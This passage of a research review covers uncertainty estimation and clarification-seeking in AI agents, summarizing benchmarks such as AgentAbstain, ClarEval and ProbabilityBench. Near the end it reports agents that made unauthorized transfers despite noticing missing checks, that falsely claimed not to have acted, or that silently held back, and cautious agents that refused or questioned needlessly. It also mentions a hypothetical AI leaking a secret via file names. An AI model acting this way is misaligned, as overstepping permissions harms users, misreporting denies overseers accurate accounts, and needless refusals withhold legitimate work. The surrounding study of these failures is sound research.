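The weight λ lies between 0.5 and 1, depending on the limits. At 0.5 both parts count equally, so the rule is the same as Chow's. At 1 the system refuses only the inputs on which a better predictor would do better. A method with good separate estimates of the two parts could follow the rule for every λ, but a method that uses a single score usually couldn't.

On most of the image collections, total risk and excess risk ranked the inputs similarly, so one score worked almost as well as two and the test was not very informative. On two collections where the rankings clearly differed, combining a method's two estimates brought its decisions only 4% and 9% closer to optimal than using the better estimate alone. Both results were still far from optimal, at 0.40 and 0.28 on a scale where 0 is optimal and 1 is a random ordering. The 2024 conclusion therefore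 largely holds, though for a different reason.

The distinction may become more important as predictors improve. When Paplhám and colleagues trained networks on the full spread of people's labels instead of one label per picture, excess risk's typical share of total risk fell from 59% to 37%, and the correlation between excess risk and total risk fell from 0.95 to 0.76. A better predictor makes fewer avoidable mistakes, so a larger share of its remaining risk comes from chance.

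The usual tests of epistemic scores also give conflicting results. Paplhám and colleagues ranked fourteen methods on CIFAR-10H by how well they detected unfamiliar pictures and by how well they found excess risk. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.18 when the unfamiliar pictures were similar to the familiar ones, and 0.04 when they were very different. A score that detects strange requests may therefore be a poor guide to where an agent is likely to be wrong for lack of knowledge.

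### Confident about one reading

Photographs with fixed labels don't raise the problem of an unclear request. Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, built a set of questions to isolate it. GPT-5 rewrote each of 539 questions in three ways, and people checked and corrected the results:

- The first version has one right answer, so any uncertainty should come from the model's lack of knowledge.
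- The second accepts any of several right answers, as in "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War."
- The third removes a needed detail from the first version, so the model ought to ask what the user means.

They then tested sixteen ways of scoring uncertainty on five models. To evaluate each method, they discarded a model's most uncertain answers first and tracked how much the quality of the rest improved. On this scale, 1 means that the bad answers were discarded first, and 0 means that the method did no better than discarding at random. An answer to an ambiguous question counted as bad unless the model asked for clarification or declined. The table gives averages over the five models for some of the methods.

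| Method | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer, mixed with ambiguous questions | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer's words | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 | 0.415 |
| Agreement among sampled answers | 0.511 | 0.386 | 0.358 | 0.320 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 | 0.425 |
| Confidence the model states | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 | 0.319 |

All sixteen methods did worse on average when missing knowledge was not the only source of uncertainty. Their scores make a good response look doubtful when a question has several right answers, and can make a bad response look safe when the question is ambiguous.

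Suppose a model knows ten desert animals and is equally likely to name any of them when a user asks for one. Each answer then has a probability of 0.1, so a method based on word probabilities will score a correct "camel" the same as a one-in-ten guess. A method that samples several answers will get different animals, such as a camel, a scorpion and a lizard, and count the disagreement as ignorance. Semantic entropy has the same problem because it groups answers by meaning, which puts different animals in different groups.

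The model may settle on one reading of an ambiguous question and answer only that. If it nearly always takes "old" to mean closed, "closed" has a high probability and ten sampled answers agree. Methods based on probability and methods based on agreement between samples then both give low uncertainty estimates, although the user may mean something else. Combining them doesn't help, because they make the same error.

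The results differ widely between models. With the smallest Llama model, semantic entropy worked slightly better on questions with several right answers than on those with one (0.640 against 0.611). The averages imply that, for the two most accurate models, its performance fell from about 0.60 on questions with one right answer to about 0.25 on those with several. Stronger models presumably know more of the right answers and so have more to choose from. If so, better knowledge would make this kind of score less useful.

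*The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) describes a theoretical result that supports the same conclusion. Tomov and colleagues proved that scores based on agreement among answers or among several models are guaranteed to track epistemic uncertainty only if there is no aleatoric uncertainty. In their experiments, these scores did little better than guessing on ambiguous questions.

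A small calculation shows how the connection fails. Suppose a question has two possible answers and, when it is ambiguous, half the people who ask it mean one and half mean the other.

| Situation | True probabilities | Model's probabilities | Spread of answers | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model half-knows a fact | 1 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| The model allows for both meanings | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 bit | 0 bits |
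| The model has settled on one meaning | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.08 bits | 2.33 bits |

If every question had one right answer, a wide spread in the model's answers would at least show that it was unsure. But when some questions are ambiguous, the same spread of 1 bit can occur with an excess risk of either 1 or 0, and the smallest spread occurs with the largest excess risk. An agent that deferred only when its answers varied would therefore proceed in the one case of the three where the excess risk is largest.

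### Separate scores for input, knowledge and decoding

One score can't show where a doubt comes from, so Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues (2026) calculate three separate scores in *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs*. For each score, they vary one part of the process, keep the others fixed and measure the semantic entropy of the answers.

1. For the input score, GPT-5-nano rewrites the question in five ways that keep its meaning, and the model answers each version once.
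2. For the knowledge score, the researchers train five small add-ons to the model on the same examples with different random seeds. Each of the resulting models answers the original question.
3. For the decoding score, the original model answers the same question five times, with some randomness in its choice of words.

They propose answering a high input score with a clarifying question, a high knowledge score with a search for information, and a high decoding score with a different way of choosing words. The table shows how well each score predicted wrong answers, measured by AUROC. TriviaQA consists of trivia questions and GSM8K of school mathematics problems.

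| Task and model | Input | Knowledge | Decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, Llama 3 (8B) | 0.705 | 0.499 | 0.731 |
| TriviaQA, Gemma 3 (27B) | 0.761 | 0.498 | 0.636 |
| GSM8K, Llama 3 (8B) | 0.518 | 0.598 | 0.533 |
| GSM8K, Gemma 3 (27B) | 0.334 | 0.500 | 0.383 |

The knowledge score was no better than guessing on TriviaQA, a test made up largely of questions whose answers a model has either learned or not. The five add-ons were small, started from the same model and were trained for one pass on the same data, so they may have made the same mistakes. This is less surprising given Young's result that the members of an ensemble can agree while the uncertainty remains.

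The input score did better, but it may not measure ambiguity. A rewording that keeps the meaning also keeps the ambiguity. "Remove the old client accounts" is as unclear as "delete the old customer accounts", and if a model takes "old" to mean closed in both, the input score will be zero. Clarification ensembling avoids this by writing versions with different meanings. A clear question can also get a high input score if the model only half-knows the answer and responds differently to different wordings. Taparia and colleagues illustrate their method with the question of which Lloyd Webber musical premiered in the US on 10 December 1993. The question's input score is 0.72, though it gives a composer, a country and an exact date. An agent that followed the proposed rule might ask the user what they meant instead of looking up the musical.

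The decoding score measures how randomly a model picks its words, which is also different from chance in the world. An agent that knows the migration fails once in fifty runs could write "2%" every time and get a decoding score of zero.

Taparia and colleagues tested only whether each score predicts errors, so the AUROCs don't show whether a score identifies the right source. They acknowledge that the three scores overlap and don't add up to a total. Still, the model was wrong on 17% of TriviaQA questions when the input and decoding scores were both low and on 83% when both were high. That is good evidence for using these two scores as warnings, but not for using them to choose between asking a question and searching.

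### Partial success in finding the source

Another approach is to read the answers instead of only measuring their spread. When asked who was prime minister of Canada in 1920, a model may answer Robert Borden in some samples and Arthur Meighen in others, while mentioning each time that the office changed hands in July. The answers disagree because "in 1920" is vague, not because the model lacks the relevant facts. In *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?*, Nan, He and colleagues (2025) gave ten such answers to a second model, o1-mini, and had it classify the cause as an ambiguous question, a gap in knowledge or both.

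They had no list of true causes to compare with these labels, so they tested the labels indirectly. They clarified every question, collected ten new answers and measured how much the entropy fell. If the labels are informative, the entropy should fall most for questions labelled ambiguous.

| Questions and model | Fall when labelled ambiguous | Fall when labelled a knowledge gap |
|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA, Llama 3 (8B) | 37.1% | 24.3% |
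| AmbigQA, GPT-3.5 | 42.1% | 30.2% |
| OpenBookQA, Llama 3 (8B) | 67.1% | 51.7% |
| OpenBookQA, GPT-3.5 | 27.7% | 23.7% |

The difference is in the expected direction in all four rows, and it remained when the Llama model diagnosed its own answers, with falls of 27.7% and 21.4% on AmbigQA. But clarification helped a good deal even where, according to the label, it shouldn't have. This may be partly because the researchers chose only questions with high entropy, some of which would have had lower entropy on a second try anyway. A clarification can also contain a fact that the model lacked. The labels therefore carry some information about the source, but an agent that relied on them would often choose the wrong remedy.

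Nan and colleagues also had the second model name the missing piece of knowledge, such as how a battery stores energy. They then searched the web for it and put a short explanation before the question. On uncertain physics questions from a difficult exam, this raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 30% to 72%. The comparison was with no explanation, so searching for the question itself might have helped as much. In a sample of 40 questions, the model still got 23 wrong with the explanation, usually because of a mistake in reasoning or arithmetic. "Missing knowledge" evidently includes problems that a look-up can't solve.

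Staliūnaitė and colleagues trained a small classifier to recognise ambiguous questions. On AmbigQA, its AUROC was 0.69 to 0.73 across five models, compared with 0.60 to 0.67 for the specification score of Vashurin and colleagues, though the two studies used different models. For one of the five models, ordinary uncertainty scores alone reached only 0.54 or 0.55, while the model's internal state (the numbers it calculates on the way to an answer) reached 0.71 to 0.73. So a model's internal state can contain a signal of ambiguity that doesn't show in how much its answers vary.

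The classifier's output also helped to predict wrong answers. A predictor that uses only semantic entropy estimated a 74% chance that a model's answer about the number of levels in Pac-Man was wrong, because the model's sampled answers varied. But the question has two right answers, 256 for the total and 21 for the number of levels before the game stops getting harder. With the ambiguity estimate added, the predicted chance of error fell to almost zero. On AmbigQA as a whole, adding the estimate raised the predictor's rejection score from 0.421 to as much as 0.513. This is the same measure as in the study by Goloburda and colleagues.

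It is doubtful that all of the gain comes from recognising ambiguity, because the classifier's estimates often helped more than the labels it had learned from. For the weakest uncertainty score on TriviaQA, the estimates raised the result from 0.204 to 0.568, while using the labels instead gave 0.196. The estimates probably contain other information about which answers are wrong, such as how difficult a question is. Staliūnaitė and colleagues also chose their settings using the same questions on which they reported AmbigQA and TriviaQA results, which they admit may make the scores too high.

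### Odds that only the testers know

None of these language tests has a true probability to compare with. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) supplies one by using small invented worlds with fully known rules. In each, a model reads a short memo and gives a probability for an outcome, such as whether a company will default on its debts. The models aren't told the odds and have to estimate them from example memos with outcomes, so the test doesn't show how they handle known odds. None of the studies here covers an agent that is told the odds, for example by a user who says that migrations fail once in fifty runs.

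ProbabilityBench measures excess risk exactly. More examples should reduce it. When Jev, a model built to give probabilities, predicted which papers reviewers would accept, its average excess risk fell from 0.248 to 0.203 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits) as the number of examples rose from 0 to 50. On the same task and over the same range, GPT-5.6 Luna's average excess risk rose from 0.199 to 0.411 nats. A developer who assumed that more examples always reduce epistemic uncertainty would have been wrong about this model.

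Knowing the rules also makes it possible to find errors in estimates of chance. Dai and colleagues tried two standard methods for estimating the lowest error rate that any predictor could reach. In two of the three worlds, the estimates often stayed above the true rate even with 4,000 examples. Someone who trusted these estimates would attribute to chance some mistakes that a better predictor could avoid.

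### Three explanations for the failures

Some of these failures come from poor estimators, and better methods could reduce them. The clearest sign of this is that a model's internal state contains a signal of ambiguity that its ordinary scores mostly miss. The knowledge score of Taparia and colleagues might also improve if it used models that differ more from each other.

In other cases, the labels may not match the model's own doubt. Nan and colleagues avoided AmbigQA's labels on the grounds that a question people call ambiguous may not be ambiguous to the model. Goloburda and colleagues gave GPT-5 an example question to imitate, about which club was first to win "all three of those tournaments in UEFA competition". A model could reasonably guess which three are meant and answer "Juventus" every time. Its uncertainty score would then be low, and this would count as an error even though the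 score accurately describes the model's state.

This excuse is less helpful for an agent, because being certain what "old" means doesn't protect the user's accounts. Researchers need a measure of a model's own uncertainty to predict its behaviour, but whether an agent should ask depends on how a careful reader would interpret the request. A score can be a good measure of only one of these.

A third explanation is that the available data can't settle the matter, however good the estimator. In one ProbabilityBench world, an AI worker leaks a secret letter half the time by hiding it in a file name. Otherwise, every letter in the name is random. An auditor who knows only that the secret is one of eight letters checks the place where it would be hidden. If one of the eight is there, the chance of a leak is 26/(26 + 8), or 76%. Learning which letter is the secret would either raise that chance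 to 96% or reduce it to zero.

In a second hypothetical world, there is no secret letter to look up, and 76% of such cases are leaks purely by chance. Most of the uncertainty in the first world is missing information, while in this one it is all chance. The auditor's records of file names and outcomes would look the same in both, so no calculation from them could show which world the auditor was in. For the same reason, Vashurin and colleagues had a language model propose possible intents.

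Collecting more outcomes for each case would solve only part of this problem. With fifty labels per photograph, we can estimate the probability of each label given that photograph, and so separate a network's excess risk from the rest, but we still can't tell whether a sharper photograph would settle the question. Even this partial separation is impossible for many of an agent's tasks, such as tonight's migration, because they can't be repeated fifty times under identical conditions.

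Evidence from outside the records can separate the sources. Nan and colleagues got some by changing the question and watching what happened to the answers. An agent often has such evidence before it starts. If its tools include a billing system with a field for unpaid invoices, it has good reason to think a look-up would settle that doubt.

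## Do agents notice an ambiguous instruction, and do they then ask?

An agent has to notice that an instruction is unclear and then ask about it, and it can fail at either step. *ClarEval* (2026), a test for programming agents, gives an example in which a user wants a list "organized". GPT-5 Coder asked whether this meant sorting, and in which order. Qwen2.5-Coder asked about other things first and took three turns to get to the sort order. CodeLlama-70B asked nothing and wrote code that sorted the list by ID in ascending order. Its output doesn't show whether it missed the ambiguity or noticed it and guessed.

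### Simulating the user's answers

Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Clarify When Necessary*, tried to predict how much a model's answer would improve if the user clarified the request. This is a narrower task than detecting ambiguity. "She's from Boston" could refer to a Boston in Georgia, but hardly anyone means that, so asking about it would waste the user's time. Asking also doesn't help if the model would still get the answer wrong after the user replied.

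Their method measures the entropy of the user's possible intents:

1. The model writes the clarifying question it would ask.
2. It then plays the user and answers that question ten times, with some randomness.
3. The score is the semantic entropy of those answers.

In one example, the model has to translate "There, on the trunk" and asks what kind of trunk the user means. If 60% of the simulated answers describe part of a car and 40% describe a storage chest, the score is 0.97 bits. The model never has to answer the original request, so its lack of knowledge should affect this score less than it affects the semantic entropy of its ordinary answers. But the score depends on how well the model imitates users. For "How many Grammy Awards does Whitney Houston have?", the score is 0.72 bits because 20% of the simulated users meant nominations, though few real users would.

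Zhang and Choi tested the method with GPT-3 and two Llama 2 models on trivia, translation and logical inference. Its AUROC for finding the answers that clarification would improve was between 0.50 and 0.63. It was the best of four methods in four of the six combinations of task and model, but often by very little. For GPT-3 on AmbigQA, its AUROC was 0.628, compared with 0.625 for the entropy of the model's ordinary answers. When GPT-3 could clarify only 30% of the questions, choosing them by either score gave 49% of the improvement from clarifying all of them. Choosing at random would have given 30%.

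A simpler method is to ask the model whether it needs a follow-up question. It achieved AUROCs of only 0.37 to 0.55, but the models tested are now several years old.

### Recognising ambiguity and answering anyway

*Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested whether ten later models recognize ambiguous questions and whether they ask for clarification. Even the newest of these models, GPT-4.1, dates from 2025. The test used 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, 575 of them ambiguous. In one condition, the model judged whether each question was ambiguous. In another, it simply had to answer, and GPT-5-nano checked whether the response contained a clarifying question. The table shows five of the models.

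| Model | Judged ambiguous: ambiguous questions | Judged ambiguous: clear questions | Asked: ambiguous questions | Asked: clear questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% | 5.4% |

GPT-4.1 recognised three quarters of the ambiguous questions but asked for clarification on only one in 300. Su and Cardie conclude that models recognise ambiguity without showing it.

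The gap is real, but "know" overstates how well the models recognize ambiguity. GPT-4.1 also called more than half of the clear questions ambiguous. Its average accuracy across ambiguous and clear questions was 62%, and the average for all ten models was 56%. Guessing would give 50%.

GPT-5-nano's labels are also inconsistent. It labelled 99.5% of GPT-4.1's responses to ambiguous questions as containing an answer, none as containing a refusal and 0.3% as containing a clarifying question. At least 99.2% should then have been classed as answers without a refusal or a question, but only 91.7% were. The true rate of asking could therefore be several points higher, but it would still be far below the rate of recognizing ambiguity.

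Relevant documents made the models even less likely to ask. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet received Wikipedia passages with an ambiguous question, it asked for clarification in 0.3% of cases, compared with 2.3% without them. GPT-4o's recognition of ambiguous questions fell from 80.3% to 62.4%. Su and Cardie suggest that models treat the passages as a sign that the question has an answer. If agents do the same, an agent that has just read the customer database may be less likely to notice that "old" is ambiguous.

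The paper attributes the guessing to training that rewards answers people find helpful, but its experiment doesn't test this explanation. The models had instructions to answer, and a wrong guess about trivia harms nobody, so a person in the same position might guess too.

### A second score for the request

Matsnev tried to get agents to act on their doubts about the user's request. At each step, the agent rates how confident it is in its next action and, separately, how unclear the request is. On the second scale, 0 means that the request specifies every detail, 0.5 means that the user probably has a preference they haven't stated, and 1 means that critical details are missing. The agent gives this second rating before it chooses an action, and the prompt requires it to ask if the rating is 0.5 or higher. An agent told to delete old accounts might be 95% sure that its command will work and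 still rate the request at 0.5.

The two baselines, ReAct+UE and Uncertainty-Aware Memory (UAM), state only their confidence in the action. UAM keeps its earlier confidence scores, but ReAct+UE doesn't. Both can ask questions, and their prompts recommend asking when the goal is ambiguous.

Matsnev adapted two existing tests by making half of the instructions incomplete. In ALFWorld-Clarification, agents do household tasks in a text-based simulation, and an incomplete instruction might be "put a mug somewhere". In WebShop-Clarification, they shop online, and the incomplete instructions lack details such as colour. An agent that asks about an incomplete instruction receives the full version. Each of five models, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-v3.2, tried 100 tasks from each test with each method.

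The main measure is F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the agent's questions that concerned incomplete instructions, and recall is the share of incomplete instructions it asked about:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The table gives averages over the five models. "Right decisions" is the share of tasks in which the agent either asked about an incomplete instruction or didn't ask about a complete one.

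| Test and method | F1 | Right decisions | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, ReAct+UE | 0.39 | 58% | 41% |
| ALFWorld, UAM | 0.50 | 63% | 41% |
| ALFWorld, two scores | 0.68 | 68% | 37% |
| WebShop, ReAct+UE | 0.18 | 32% | 10% |
| WebShop, UAM | 0.21 | 29% | 8% |
| WebShop, two scores | 0.46 | 49% | 10% |

On ALFWorld, the second score raised F1 by 73% over ReAct+UE and by 36% over UAM. But an agent that always asks would have a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of 0.67. That is about the same as the two-score method on ALFWorld and much better than it on WebShop. The share of right decisions is a fairer measure, because always asking would get only 50%. By that measure, the method helps on ALFWorld.

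The WebShop results are strange, since every method made fewer right decisions than an agent that never asks. Judging by its figures, DeepSeek with ReAct+UE asked about 31 of the 50 complete instructions and only 5 of the 50 incomplete ones. Perhaps agents asked when they couldn't find a product with all the listed features, which would happen more often with longer instructions. If so, this test is weak evidence of whether they notice ambiguity.

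Better questions didn't lead to more completed tasks either. DeepSeek accounts for most of the drop in task completion on ALFWorld. With two scores, it asked about 93% of the incomplete instructions, but it also asked about many complete ones, which left its precision at 0.59. It completed 23% of the tasks instead of 54%.

Matsnev also tried other thresholds. On ALFWorld, the average F1 was 0.71 with a threshold of 0.25, 0.68 with 0.5 and 0.50 with 0.75. On WebShop, the figures were 0.46, 0.46 and 0.29. Individual models differed widely. GPT-5.1 asked about 48% of ALFWorld's incomplete instructions at 0.5 but only 4% at 0.75. DeepSeek did best at 0.75, where its F1 was 0.88 instead of 0.72. The models evidently use the scale differently, so a developer would have to choose a threshold for each model.

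Matsnev admits several limits:

- Extra reporting seems to distract agents from the task. Across five tests, three of them without added ambiguity, the average completion rate was 28.6% with ReAct+UE, 27.8% with UAM and 27.0% with two scores. In some of the failures, the agent reasoned at length about whether the request was complete and hardly at all about what to do.
- The agents were overconfident in their actions with all three methods.
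- Combining the confidence scores from every step seemed to predict failure on ALFWorld very well, with AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.96 for GPT-5.1. But random numbers combined in the same way had 0.92 to 0.94, because failed attempts took more steps.
- Deleting words from an instruction is an artificial way to make it ambiguous, and the scoring ignores how good the agent's question is.

The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of the second score. The two-score prompt told agents to be meticulous about anything the request left open and required them to ask above the threshold, whereas the baselines had no rule linking their confidence to asking. A fairer baseline would have to ask whenever its single score fell below a cut-off. Another useful comparison would be an agent with no scores, told only to look for missing details and ask about them.

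### A separate agent to find the gaps

Edwards and Schuster (2026), in *Ask or Assume?*, separate the two jobs more completely, using a multi-agent system that keeps the search for missing information apart from the programming. They tested it on a version of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems, in which the instructions lack important context. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system solved 69.4% of the problems, while a standard single agent solved 61.2%, a difference of 41 problems. The system did as well as agents that had the full instructions.

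The system has both a separate step devoted to gaps in the instructions and an extra agent, so the 8.2-point difference from the single agent could come from either. An extra agent adds computation and a second look at the problem, which could help even when nothing is missing from the instructions.

Three comparisons would help to tell them apart. A single agent could check the instructions as a separate step before it starts programming. If separating the check from the programming matters most, this agent should get most of the gain. Two agents that both work on the program, without specifically looking for gaps in the instructions, should get little of it. On complete instructions, the full system should do no better than the single agent.

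The system asked few questions about simple problems and more about complex ones, which is some evidence that it is selective. But complex problems also give an agent more to be unsure about, even when the instructions are complete.

*CONTRA* (2026) reports that this method often misses necessary questions because it relies on the model to decide whether to ask. CONTRA instead searches broadly for possible questions and then filters out the unnecessary ones. With both methods limited to five questions, CONTRA had a higher F1 than the method of Edwards and Schuster for all four coding agents, including those built on GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. So even agents built on fairly recent models may miss questions that a more thorough search would find.

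### Agents that see the problem and carry on

A test that only counts the times an agent fails to ask would favour an agent that asks about everything. Liu and colleagues avoid this in AgentAbstain by pairing each task where the agent should act with one where it should hold back, and giving credit only if it gets both right. An agent that always acts or always holds back therefore scores zero, and one that acts at random can't score above 25%.

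The 17 models did the task properly in 80.6% of the cases where they should have acted, but held back in only 59.1% of the cases where they should have held back. They did worse on ambiguous requests than on most other kinds, getting both halves right in about 39% of the ambiguous pairs on average. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model overall, got both halves right in 33.3% of the ambiguous pairs and 96.7% of the pairs where it lacked the right tools.

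Caution can also keep an agent from completing tasks it should do. Claude Opus 4.7 was the best at holding back, scoring 79.0%, but it completed only 76.5% of the tasks it should have done. Some of those failures were presumably needless questions or refusals. Gemini 3 Flash scored 43.6% at holding back but completed 91.7% of the tasks it should have done.

An agent can also hold back without telling anyone. To pass, it had to refrain from the action and also refuse or ask for clarification. In the tasks where agents should have held back:

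- 59.9% of attempts met both conditions.
- In 17.8%, the agent didn't act but never said so. In the deletion example, the user wouldn't know that the old accounts were still there.
- In 19.7%, the agent neither held back nor objected.
- In 2.6%, the agent acted and then claimed that it hadn't.

Some agents acknowledged a problem and carried on. GPT-5.4 read out a label marking material as confidential and embargoed, then produced the material. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 noted that a required check was missing but still made unauthorised transfers of $500. Three models tried to transfer $5,000,000 and failed only because the simulated account held too little money, which Liu and colleagues call "accidental safety". Checking only the final balance would have made these three models appear careful.

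These examples are striking, but the researchers picked them from thousands of attempts. More broadly, in tasks where the reason to stop appeared only after the agent had started, 74% of failures involved an agent going ahead after a tool had returned the relevant information. That doesn't prove the agents understood the information, since a model can fail to recognise a contradiction in its input.

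Agents refused or asked about as often when the task would change data (63.0% of cases) as when it only required a report (62.0%). *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji et al., 2026) reports a similar result for agents that manage computer systems. When instructions were incomplete, agents crossed at least one boundary on what they should do in 55.8–67.8% of runs, and signs that an action could cause widespread damage barely reduced their tendency to act.

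### Is the difficulty noticing or asking?

The results of Su and Cardie suggest that reluctance to ask is the first obstacle, because GPT-4.1 asked much less often than its own judgements would justify. But suppose we fixed this by making it ask whenever it judged a request ambiguous. Let a question have a loss of 1 and a wrong action a loss of 10. Assume that a guess about an ambiguous request is wrong half the time, and that the user's answer always settles the matter. With GPT-4.1's rates of recognition, the average losses per request would be:

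| Share of requests that are ambiguous | Never ask | Always ask | Ask when judged ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.66 |
| 25% | 1.25 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| 50% | 2.50 | 1.00 | 1.25 |

The model's judgement of whether a request is ambiguous is worth using only when about 15% to 33% of requests are ambiguous. Below that range it would be better never to ask, and above it always to ask. So even an agent willing to ask would soon be limited by how well it detects ambiguity.

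An agent's willingness to ask seems easier to change. On ALFWorld, GLM-4.7 asked about 4.5% of incomplete instructions with ReAct+UE and 61% with Matsnev's two-score prompt, but its precision fell from 0.99 to 0.74. Suri and colleagues showed with a small model that training can also help. Teaching an agent which requests need a question is harder, as DeepSeek's needless questions show.

If the agents' only problem were unwillingness to ask, a single confidence score could still be enough. The agents would have had the information they needed and lacked only a rule that made them use it. A single score, with a strict requirement to ask below some threshold, might have done as well as Matsnev's two scores. Zhang and Choi's results also support the single-score view, because the spread of a model's ordinary answers was nearly as good a guide as the entropy of simulated intents.

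The detection problem is harder to solve. Goloburda and colleagues found that a model that has settled on one reading of a question can be very confident in its answer. If an agent told to delete "old" accounts is 99% sure that this means the closed ones, because it never considered another meaning, only a confidence threshold above 99% would make it ask, and that threshold would also make it ask about nearly everything else. The agent needs a separate check for ambiguity, such as the specification score of Vashurin and colleagues or the classifier of Staliūnaitė and colleagues, although neither is very accurate yet.

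The model that does the task doesn't have to check the request itself. Scale AI's *HiL-Dynamics* argues that knowing when to bring in a person is now a capability of the whole agentic system, including the software around the model. Someone defending a single score could have a separate detector examine the request and lower the agent's score whenever it finds a gap. The lower score would make the agent stop, but the agent couldn't tell from it whether to question the user or check the database.

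## Which reason should lead to which response

For each reason an agent might stop, the table lists the response that can help, the response that would be wasted and the usual mistake.

| Reason | Response that can help | Wasted response | Usual mistake | Basis of the match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear instruction | Clarification | Reading records that don't bear on what the user meant | Acting on the likelier reading | Published proposals |
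| Missing fact | Look-up, or somebody who knows | Asking the user to rephrase the request | Blaming the wording | Published proposals |
| Chance | A hedge, or the user's acceptance of stated odds | More look-ups | Treating bad odds as a gap in knowledge | Mostly inference |
| High stakes under certainty | Approval, or a reversible version | Look-up or clarification | Treating confidence as permission | Published rules |

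The table's responses to unclear instructions and missing facts come from Li and colleagues, among others. OpenAI and Anthropic publish rules for high-stakes actions. Vashurin and colleagues recommend making no prediction when the uncertainty comes from chance, so the table's responses to chance are mostly inferences. The column of wasted responses is also inferred, based on the value of information.

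### Hard cases

The user often doesn't know the missing fact. If the billing system is down, asking the user whether an account has an unpaid invoice is pointless, but the user may know who keeps the invoices. If nobody can answer before midnight, the agent has to treat the missing fact as a matter of chance. It can tell the user that about 10% of closed accounts have an unpaid invoice, or leave those accounts alone.

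An agent doesn't need to ask which reading of an instruction is right if they all call for the same action. Li and colleagues' measure of ambiguity is zero in such a case, but it compares only the next actions that the readings favour, so it can be zero even if the readings call for different actions later. For example, the agent might begin by exporting the customer list whether "old" means closed or unused, so it could put off its question. Putting it off is a mistake if the user logs off in the meantime, or if the shared step is irreversible, as it was for the agents in AgentAbstain that cancelled a flight before looking for a seat.

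A look-up might show which reading the user meant. For example, last year's request for the same clean-up may include the words "closed accounts only", and reading it is less trouble for everyone than asking the user. Li and colleagues' agent wouldn't look for that request, because it asks the user whenever ambiguity is above a threshold and considers look-ups only after that. Li and colleagues chose this order because the right look-up may depend on what the user wants.

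Checking can also do harm. In some systems, opening an account updates its "last used" date, which would destroy the evidence the agent needs. Li and colleagues avoid this by allowing only checks that can't change anything. An agent without such checks has to include the possible harm in the expected loss. If a query has a fixed loss of 0.5 and a 1% chance of crashing the server, a loss of 100, its expected loss is 1.5. Asking the user, a loss of 1 in the earlier example, would be better if the user knew the answer.

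When an instruction is unclear and the stakes are high, the agent can clarify the instruction and ask for approval in one message, such as "Shall I permanently delete the 3,100 closed accounts and keep the ones that are only unused?" But if the agent hasn't checked for unpaid invoices, the user may approve the deletion without knowing that about 310 of these customers owe money.

### An order of checks

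These cases suggest the following order, which is an inference and not a tested procedure:

1. Work out whether any doubt could change the action. If none could, go to step 5.
2. Make the cheap, harmless look-ups that might settle the facts or the user's meaning.
3. Ask the user about whatever is still unclear, in one message.
4. Look up any facts that the answer has made relevant.
5. Reduce the risk that remains, and estimate the odds of failure.
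6. If the action is grave or permanent, choose a reversible version or seek approval for the final list at the stated odds.

Approval comes last because the user can't properly consent to an action whose details may still change.

The order of steps 2 and 3 depends on the costs. Let a look-up cost L and a question cost Q. Let q be the chance that the look-up makes the question unnecessary, and r the chance that the answer makes the look-up unnecessary. The expected costs are:

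- looking first: L + (1 − q)Q
- asking first: Q + (1 − r)L

Looking first is therefore cheaper when qQ is greater than rL.

In the introduction's example, a customer closed an account last month. If "old" means closed (probability 0.6), deleting the account is right whatever the login record shows. If the login record shows that nobody had used the account for years (probability 0.5), deleting it is right on either reading of "old", so the agent doesn't need to ask. If a look-up carries a penalty of 0.5 and a question a penalty of 1, the average total penalty is 1.0 for looking first and 1.2 for asking first.

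For ten such accounts, asking first is better because one answer about "old" covers every account, while a login record covers only one. Ten look-ups cost 5 and would almost certainly leave at least one account that needs the question, for a total of about 6. Asking first costs 1, plus another 5 in the 40% of cases where the login records matter, for an average of 3. Li and colleagues' order therefore suits large batches better than single items.

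The order fails in several situations. If the user is about to leave, the agent should ask first, even if a look-up would take less effort. Approval can go out of date, for instance if a customer reopens an account between the user's "yes" and the deletion. An agent that judges each look-up separately will skip a pair that is useful only together, like the scrambled flag and its key. The most serious weakness is in step 1, where an agent that is wrongly certain that "old" means closed will find no doubt and never ask.

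### Can models tell which remedy they need?

Liu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Do not Abstain! Identify and Solve the Uncertainty*, tested whether models can choose between searching for documents, asking the user and reasoning further. Their benchmark, ConfuseBench, has 650 cases from five collections, which cover general questions, expert and technical help, and the use of tools. The researchers decided which remedy each case needed by testing a model on different versions of it:

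- If the model answered correctly with all the relevant documents but failed when some were missing, the case needed a search.
- If it failed on a vague version of the question but succeeded after a clarification, the case needed a question to the user. For AmbigQA, the researchers used questions that were already ambiguous.
- If it failed even with all the documents, the case needed more reasoning.

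An agent sometimes has all the information and still can't work out the answer. This report's four reasons don't cover this kind of limited ability. In Li and colleagues' sample of 19,022 customer service events, 1,751 concerned a calculation that the agent needed to check. In one, the agent arrived at $255 when the evidence from its tools gave $305.

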